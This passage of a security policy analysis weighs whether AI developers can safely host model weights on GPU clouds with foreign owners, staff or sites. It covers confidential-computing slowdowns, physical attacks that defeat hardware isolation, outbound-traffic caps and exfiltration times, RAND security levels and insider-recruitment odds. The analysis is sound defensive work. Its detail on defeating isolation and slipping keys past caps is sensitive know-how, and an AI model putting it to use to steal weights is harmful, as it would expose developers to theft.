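Other teams have measured smaller performance losses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a loss of 4–8% on H100s, which shrank with larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs on one eight-B200 server, changing only the confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance.

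| Source | Hardware | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Answering users | 4–8% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Answering users, standard settings | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering users, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering users, tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Nvidia | Up to eight GPUs | Answering users | 2% |

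The low figures for tuned software are plausible, but Nvidia sells the hardware, Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for another company, Phala. Yin and Wang also ran most of their B300 tests only once. Chrapek and colleagues, at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, are more independent but tested older GPUs. A developer with ordinary software will probably lose more performance until its engineers adapt the software. The engineers will also have fewer tools for finding problems, because confidential mode turns off detailed performance measurements that could leak information.

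### Models that need more than one server

Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid found a 13% slowdown, which would extend a 30-day run to about 34 days. With a faster 8-bit number format, the slowdown was 24%, which would extend a 30-day run to about 37 days.

These figures are for one server, while developers train the largest models on thousands. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data must go through the main memory of both servers. On the B200 machine, the encrypted path between processor and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second. Modern training clusters often have 50 gigabytes a second of network capacity per GPU, so the detour could make exchanges between servers about five times slower. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this slowdown, and Yin and Wang also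 left out networks between servers. There is little evidence so far that a developer could train a leading model this way at an acceptable cost.

The same limit can affect models that only answer users. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so it does not fit in one server with eight B200s, which have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. The developer can halve the model's size by storing each parameter in one byte, or use larger hardware. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts the links among 72 GPUs in a rack, according to VentureBeat. One rack is enough to run a very large model, but training one would still need many racks.

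Nvidia and the processor makers also support a new standard, TDISP, that lets a confidential virtual machine work directly with GPUs and network cards. It could remove the detour once all the parts support it.

### What the developer still has to trust

Confidential computing moves much of the customer's trust from the provider to the chip makers. Gu and colleagues found that most of the GPU's security system is closed to outside inspection. Nvidia signs the firmware, so it could in principle sign a version that leaks data, and a government could try to order it to. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so a French developer that uses confidential computing on a Dutch provider's machines would depend less on the Dutch company but still depend on companies that the US government can give orders to.

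Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's and AMD's hardware isolation that only firmware updates could fix, and the provider normally installs those updates. The developer's key server can withhold keys from machines with old firmware, but the model may then go offline until the provider updates the firmware.

Physical access is a more serious weakness when the suspected attacker is the provider or its host state. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated isolation schemes from Intel and AMD in projects called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. TEE.fail showed that such an attack could also undermine Nvidia's protections, which rely on the processor's. The researchers' equipment cost no more than about $1,000, the amount RAND assumes a hobbyist can spend, but the work took far more skill than a hobbyist has.

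Intel and AMD responded that these products aren't designed to stop such attacks. In their paper for Nvidia, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks" but exclude "sophisticated" ones. That limit is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers on the internet, but much less reassuring for one worried about a state, which can send a trained technician into a building on its own territory. Attestation doesn't help much here because it identifies the chip but not the building it is in.

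The developer's own staff can also defeat the system, because anyone who can add software to the approved list could approve a version that copies the weights out. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect its more capable models, to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats it covers. A developer that requires family histories from its provider's engineers should ask similar questions of the few employees who control its key server, and require two of them to approve each change.

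With confidential computing, an engineer in Amsterdam with administrator rights could no longer read a Nebius customer's model weights remotely. It would then be more important to vet a technician at Hüüru who has no login but can open the servers.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A large model is slow to steal over a restricted connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it out takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 83 days if the data center lets out only 1 gigabyte per hour.

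| Copy of a trillion-parameter model | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabyte an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 83 days |
| One byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 42 days |
| Half a byte per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 21 days |

A thief can choose a smaller copy, which usually works slightly less well, so the developer should plan for the case in the bottom row. A competent security team that is looking for a steady leak still has time to notice it in three weeks.

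According to its ASL-3 report, Anthropic introduced such controls with its ASL-3 standard in 2025, alongside two-person authorization, and aimed them at non-state attackers. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, says the controls are meant to prevent anyone from stealing the entire weights.

The cap has to leave room for the model's answers. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so 1 gigabyte an hour allows roughly 69,000 tokens a second. That is about the combined output of 12 eight-GPU servers in Asad and Grunseid's busiest test, not counting the formatting around each answer. A service with 1,200 such servers would need a cap of at least 100 gigabytes an hour, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could send out the 2-terabyte copy in 20 hours. Large services therefore need a separate cap for each group of servers and an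 alarm on their combined traffic. They also need a separate, closely watched channel for moving checkpoints and backups.

A cap slows the theft of weights over the network, whether by a recruited engineer, a hacker, or malicious code that an owner has slipped into an update. It doesn't stop a technician from carrying out a disk, and it does little to prevent the theft of a decryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long and fits under any cap. A thief who already has the encrypted files, for example from the provider's backups, needs only the key. The cap should therefore also cover encrypted copies, and the developer should regularly change the keys and delete old copies.

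A provider that controls the cap can remove it, and a state can order the provider to do so. The developer should set the cap on network equipment that the provider's engineers can't configure, and set a second cap in the approved software inside the confidential virtual machine. The provider's technicians could still bypass the network equipment with a cable, but only encrypted data should reach that cable, so they would also have to defeat the isolation.

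### The effect on each route

The table covers the four routes by which a state could reach the weights: the provider's owners, its staff, legal orders and control of the site. Each entry applies when the measure works as designed and the developer uses no other measure.

| Measure | Owners | Staff | Legal order to the provider | Control of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage encryption, with the developer holding the keys | Narrows: protects stored files, but not a running model | Narrows, for the same reason | Narrows: the provider can hand over only encrypted files unless the model is running | Closes the seizure of disks; leaves running machines open |
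| Confidential computing, with the developer releasing the keys | Closes access through software; leaves physical tampering open | Closes remote access; leaves skilled technicians open | Narrows: the provider has no readable copy, but a state may order it to help with tampering | Narrows: police can't simply copy the memory, but a skilled team might |
| Outbound cap that the provider controls | Leaves open: the owner can have it removed | Narrows, for staff who can't change it | Leaves open | Leaves open |
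| Outbound cap that the developer controls | Narrows: slows any theft over the network | Narrows, for the same reason | Narrows: officers have to collect the data on site | Leaves open |

Confidential computing and a cap that the developer controls work better together. A recruited engineer would have to exploit an unknown flaw in the isolation and then copy the weights undetected for several weeks. The combination adds less against a state that controls the site, because its agents can carry the weights out of the building once they defeat the isolation.

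Encryption and hardware isolation protect against some legal orders but not others. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a subpoena can't force a provider to reveal users' requests if the provider can't read them, and the same reasoning applies to weights. This is right about an order to hand over a file. Some states can demand more, such as help in entering equipment, and such an order could turn the provider's own technicians into the skilled team that the isolation was not built to stop. Encryption also gives no protection if a state orders the developer to release the key, although the developer at least knows about the order and can contest it.

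## Whether foreign ties rule out a provider when the attacker is a state

Encryption and isolation can stop most of a provider's staff from reading a running model, but a state that controls the building or can pressure a technician with the right access may still get the weights. A developer therefore has to decide whether some foreign ties are serious enough to rule a provider out. RAND designed security levels SL4 and SL5 to protect against state attackers, so they are the obvious place to look for a rule.

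### What SL4 and SL5 require

The table compares RAND's 2024 requirements with the draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. Each RAND level also includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Area | SL4, RAND | SL5, RAND | SL5, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Reliability checks like those for US nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works on the system alone; people at risk get bodyguards and counterintelligence help | Five vetting tiers; only the top tier may enter unescorted, and always in pairs |
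| Supply chain | Audited hardware code and a short list of approved programs | Software and hardware made in-house or recommended by extremely reliable sources | Continuous checks on suppliers and their subcontractors |
| Sites | At least a separate room, guarded at all times | Armed guards and a completely isolated network | Windowless, shielded rooms built to US intelligence standards |
| Outside operators | No access to the weights or the protected machines | The same | Entry only under constant escort |

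RAND and Thiergart et al. both set conditions that some foreign-linked providers would find hard to meet, but neither bars foreign owners, staff or sites.

At SL4, RAND wants AI developers to vet their own investors, and suggests using the Pentagon's FOCI guidelines to decide whom to check. From SL3 upward, it also requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. A developer following both rules would have to ask about its GPU cloud's investors too.

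For staff vetting, Thiergart and colleagues build on a NIST control whose guidance lists citizenship and nationality among the criteria for screening outside developers. They require employees at the third vetting tier and above to report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above to give notice of travel. But they leave open how to screen non-US citizens and international offices to an equivalent standard, which suggests that they do not mean to exclude both.

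RAND's SL5 could be stricter in practice. It calls for protection equivalent to that given to top secret compartmented intelligence, which the United States normally shows only to its own citizens. But RAND does not mention citizenship or require government accreditation.

The draft standard allows a network to span several sites if each meets the requirements. The US government builds similar rooms abroad, with extra rules about who constructs them. Rooms in embassies have diplomatic protection from the local police, but a commercial data center in the same city would not.

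The rule that would exclude the most providers applies to domestic and foreign companies alike. At SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected machines. A GPU cloud is a third party, so its engineers could not administer the cluster, whether they worked in Ohio or Amsterdam. RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot meet SL4 but that a more "boutique" service might. For example, the provider could supply the building, power and hardware while the developer's own staff run the machines.

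SL4 is also hard to reconcile with a popular chatbot. RAND suggests using hardware to limit all data leaving the protected machines each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need five years to send out even a copy compressed to half a terabyte. But the limit also allows only about 800 tokens a second, and a single server in one of Yin and Wang's tests produced almost six times that. RAND says the threshold needs more research. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers development, training and internal use, on a network with no external connections.

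### The case for disqualification

There appears to be no prominent published argument for keeping model weights away from every foreign-linked GPU cloud. The closest positions come from officials protecting government systems, such as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who objected to any foreign engineers on Pentagon systems, and the Dutch officials who blocked Solvinity's sale to an American company. Applied to model weights, their reasoning would be:

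1. A foreign state can give orders to, or threaten, people connected to the provider.
2. Some of those people can reach the weights or change the software that protects them.
3. The developer may never notice, and it can't get stolen weights back.
4. A provider without foreign ties would not have this problem.
5. The developer should therefore never use a provider with foreign ties.

The fourth step is the weakest. Ahmad Abouammo was an American at an American company when he took Saudi money, and Microsoft is an American company that let engineers in China write commands for Pentagon systems. RAND also asked experts how likely attackers in each category were to succeed with particular methods against an arbitrary target:

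| Method | OC3, such as a crime syndicate | OC4, a state's standard operation | OC5, a top state's priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and voluntary cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Leverage over the organization | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These figures are rough averages of expert opinion, not measured success rates. They do not depend on the target having foreign ties, so the experts evidently thought a capable state could recruit insiders at companies of any nationality. A domestic provider may still be safer, but only if its other protections are as good. A domestic provider that gives 200 engineers standing access to decrypted weights could easily be riskier than a foreign one that gives ten engineers that access.

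The argument for ruling out a provider with foreign ties is much stronger when a hostile state can openly command the whole company. The state then doesn't need to find a vulnerable employee or hide its actions from management. Using a domestic provider would remove the state's power to command the company.

### The case for managing the risk

A state's power over a GPU cloud provider is useful to it only if that power leads to the model weights, and reaching them requires a particular person, program or place. A developer can block or monitor each of these, and once it has, the argument goes, it can use a provider with foreign ties. DCSA, the Pentagon's contractor-security agency, takes this approach when it lets foreign-owned companies do classified work, and the trade association BSA took a similar one when it objected to France's cloud rules.

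This works only if the developer can tell that the protections are still in place. DCSA reviews its contractors every year and can threaten their classified business, while a private developer has only the inspection rights in its contract. Even the Pentagon took nearly a decade to learn that engineers in China were supporting its cloud.

Self-certification would not solve this. Thiergart and colleagues would let a company's own security chief approve its SL5 facilities, but they list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. A developer should therefore rely most on controls it operates itself, such as holding the encryption keys and limiting outbound traffic. It has to trust the provider more when it can't operate these controls, as in training across thousands of GPUs.

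### The claim that a top state will get in anyway

Defenders of foreign-linked providers could also argue that nationality hardly matters, because no commercial cloud can stop a leading intelligence service. The premise has some support. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, and the speaker noted that the information is not public. RAND's 2024 doubts about reaching SL5 also support the premise.

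Foreign ties can still matter when a state has other ways to steal the weights. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of stealing them from a provider without foreign ties, and a foreign tie gives it a separate, independent 20% chance. The total rises only to 92%. But if the state starts with a 30% chance, the same tie raises the total to 44%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that having other routes makes a foreign tie unimportant only where theft is already almost certain.

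Even the most capable states cannot give every target top priority. RAND's highest category of attack, OC5, covers only a handful of operations, while leading states can carry out operations in the category below it, OC4, more than 100 times a year. A theft that would otherwise take years and a very large budget might become routine if the state can threaten an engineer's parents. Foreign ties therefore probably matter most for developers valuable enough to attract a state's attention but not valuable enough to be a top priority.

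The argument does point to a common mistake in priorities. A developer that hasn't limited who can copy its weights will gain more by doing so than by replacing a provider over a 2% foreign shareholder.

### What developers have promised

In their published policies, developers say more about which attackers they plan for than about which cloud companies they will use. The 2025 version of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered criminal groups and ordinary insiders but excluded state-compromised insiders and state programs that specifically target the company. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. This requirement would apply to a foreign GPU cloud, but it did not limit who could own the partner or the nationality of its staff.

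The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels, recommending protection in line with SL2 for models with several dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The recommendations were for the whole industry and did not specify which cloud partners would qualify. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed security practices, including controls on access and suppliers, without tying them to RAND's levels.

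So a developer can comply with its published policy and still be vulnerable to the kind of attack that makes a provider's foreign ties dangerous. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for a model that would add little to a state's own capabilities. But complying with the policy would be a poor reason to assure customers or the public that a foreign-linked site is safe from a foreign intelligence service.

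Developers are helping to prepare for stronger protection. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and the security chief of the GPU cloud Fluidstack for contributing to the SL5 draft. They add that these contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft, and contributing does not commit the companies to following it.

### Where frontier developers rent computing

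Several leading developers have signed or announced deals involving foreign-linked companies. The table relies mainly on the companies' own announcements up to the end of 2025, and some plans may have changed.

| Developer | Company and foreign link | What was announced |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nebius, based in the Netherlands | Dedicated capacity in New Jersey, worth up to $19.4 billion |
| Meta | Nebius | Computing capacity worth about $3 billion |
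| Anthropic | Fluidstack, founded in the United Kingdom | A $50 billion plan for data centers, starting in Texas and New York |
| OpenAI | G42, based in the United Arab Emirates | A planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, built by G42 |
| OpenAI | Crusoe, an American company with an Abu Dhabi investor | A data center in Abilene, Texas, built by Crusoe, with machines run by Oracle |

A computing contract shows that a developer trusts the provider with some of its work, which could be serving an older model, running small experiments or preparing training data. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so some of its jobs might involve nothing a thief would need to steal.

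Abilene is the clearest case of frontier work. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had begun early training and inference there and was using the capacity for its next-generation research, so some valuable weights were probably on those machines. But Crusoe's role at the site is closer to a landlord's than a cloud operator's, and its Gulf investor is one of many and has only a distant connection to the servers. Abilene is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI accepts a remote Gulf connection than that it would give administrator rights to a Gulf-controlled company.

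For the other deals, no one has publicly confirmed that the developer's most sensitive weights are on the provider's machines. A developer would have good reason not to announce this, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence either way. Microsoft's contract doesn't prove that Nebius is safe for every model, nor does the lack of a named model prove that Microsoft distrusts Nebius.

### Whose weights, and which state

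An American developer worried about Russia should look closely at Nebius, because some of the people who write and run its software may have relatives in Russia. Nebius's Dutch headquarters matters less, since Dutch intelligence is unlikely to pass the weights to Moscow. The developer should also ask an American competitor about its staff, because a Russian recruiter would be just as interested in an engineer there.

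A French developer worried about American orders would rank providers very differently. An American-owned cloud is the worst choice, however few foreign employees it has, because a US court can order the parent company to produce the files. Nebius would offer only partial protection, because American courts could reach it through its Nasdaq listing and its data centers in the United States. A European provider with no American business would be harder to compel. The developer could also keep the encryption keys itself, but it would still depend on American chip makers for the hardware isolation.

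The French developer may also find it harder to get SL5 protection. RAND expects SL5 to need help from the national security community, and Nevo's proposed sprint is meant to secure American AI assets. A French company could ask its own government for similar help, but that would bring another state closer to its weights.

A developer of any nationality has to consider China, which has highly capable hackers and doesn't need a shareholder in the provider to attack it. A provider's ties to China still matter if its engineers work there, if its staff have close family there, or if a Chinese company controls it. The location of each provider's support teams is more relevant to this risk than Nebius's past in Russia, which has very little bearing on it.

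### One test for four providers

A developer can compare these situations by naming a hostile state and asking whether it could use legal orders or threats to control the provider's owner, staff, company or site. If it could, the next question is whether a separation would remove that power. The table uses the state most relevant to each provider.

| Provider and hostile state | Owner | Staff | Company | Site | Does separation remove the power? |
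|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned cloud with support staff in a hostile state | No | Yes, those who live there | Partly, through its local subsidiary | No, if the servers are elsewhere | Mostly, if nobody there can log in, dictate commands or write control-plane code |
| Nebius, facing Russia | Not by law, though threats are possible | Some may be open to threats against relatives | No known business there | No | Partly: it can limit who reaches the weights, but the same staff may write the software |
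| Allied-country cloud with a Gulf state investor, facing that state | Yes, but only as far as the investor's rights go | Only those who live there | Only if it has business there | Only if the servers are there | Yes for a small stake, but not for a site in the Gulf |
| Company controlled from a country of concern, facing that country | Yes | Yes, at headquarters | Yes | Only if the servers are there | Rarely, because the subsidiary still depends on its parent's software and money |

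American ownership does not guarantee the least exposure to a foreign state. Before July 2025, engineers in China wrote commands for Microsoft's Pentagon cloud, and Chinese police could have gone to their homes. Nebius reports that it has no employees in Russia, so Russia would have to apply pressure less directly. Microsoft's service was probably more exposed to China through its staff than Nebius is to Russia, even though escorts entered the engineers' commands.

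Microsoft's problem was easier to fix, however, because it could move the work to engineers in another country. Nebius can't relocate engineers' parents who live in Russia, but it could ask the few people with access to decrypted weights about their families, and require a colleague without similar ties to approve each repair. An American subsidiary with an independent board would help less, because Russia would most plausibly act through an engineer rather than through an order from Nebius's management.

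Whether a Gulf investor rules out a provider depends on the investor's rights and on where the servers are. A fund that owns 3% and has no board seat can't give the provider's staff orders. If the fund can appoint the technology chief, it may be able to influence who gets administrator rights, and the provider would have to remove that power. If the servers are in Abu Dhabi, the shareholders' agreement can't restrain the police there.

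A company controlled from a country of concern fails for several reasons. Its headquarters would still supply the code even if its servers were in Finland and only Finns ran them. A developer could trust it only if a subsidiary reviewed every update and could operate without the parent. A subsidiary that independent is unlikely to exist unless a government has forced the parent to create it.

### Which weights can go where

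These verdicts apply only if the state named above is the attacker and is running a standard operation. None of them means that a provider can protect against a top-priority operation, which no commercial provider, foreign or domestic, has publicly shown it can stop.

| Provider | Low-value weights | Frontier inference | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned cloud with support staff in a hostile state | Yes | Yes, after cutting off access from that state | Yes, if nobody there can write control-plane code either |
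| Nebius, facing Russia | Yes | Yes, with isolation and keys that the developer controls | Not on its managed or shared cloud; possibly on machines the developer runs itself |
| Allied-country cloud with a Gulf state investor | Yes | Yes outside the Gulf, with the same protections | Yes outside the Gulf, if the investor has no special rights |
| Company controlled from a country of concern | Only if the weights are already public | No | No |

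Weights have low value if anyone can already download them or the developer could replace them cheaply. If retraining a small model costs $50,000 and a foreign tie adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of theft, the tie adds $500 a year to the expected loss. A slightly lower rental price would save more than that. This calculation leaves out customers' data, which may be worth more than the model and may be subject to export or data-security rules. A hostile provider could also alter the model or read users' questions, even if the weights are public.

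Foreign ties need not rule out a provider for running one of the most capable models for users, because confidential computing can keep the provider's remote engineers from reading the weights. The developer should rent dedicated machines in a separate room, release the decryption keys itself and control the limit on outbound traffic. It should also vet the technicians who can open the servers, since confidential computing does not stop skilled physical attacks. If the provider refuses any of these conditions, the developer should keep its best model elsewhere.

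That still falls short of RAND's SL4, which calls for isolation that resists physical attacks and a much tighter limit on output. RAND's long-term answer is a sealed device that runs the model but can't release its weights. RAND knew of none in 2024. A working version would make the provider's nationality much less important, although RAND would still keep the devices in a protected environment.

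Training a frontier model gives the provider's staff more opportunities to steal. Confidential computing is unproven across the thousands of servers involved, so an administrator can probably read the weights. Each checkpoint is another copy that could be stolen. The machines also hold the code and methods used to train the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting this knowledge from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel.

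An American developer worried about Russia should therefore not train its best model on a cluster that Nebius administers, even though there is no public evidence that Russia has ever used Nebius to steal anything. It could reconsider if Nebius supplied only the building and bare machines, and the developer's own staff checked the firmware, ran everything above it, controlled the network leaving the building, and escorted every Nebius technician. Many developers would find it simpler to train on their own machines and rent from Nebius for less sensitive work.
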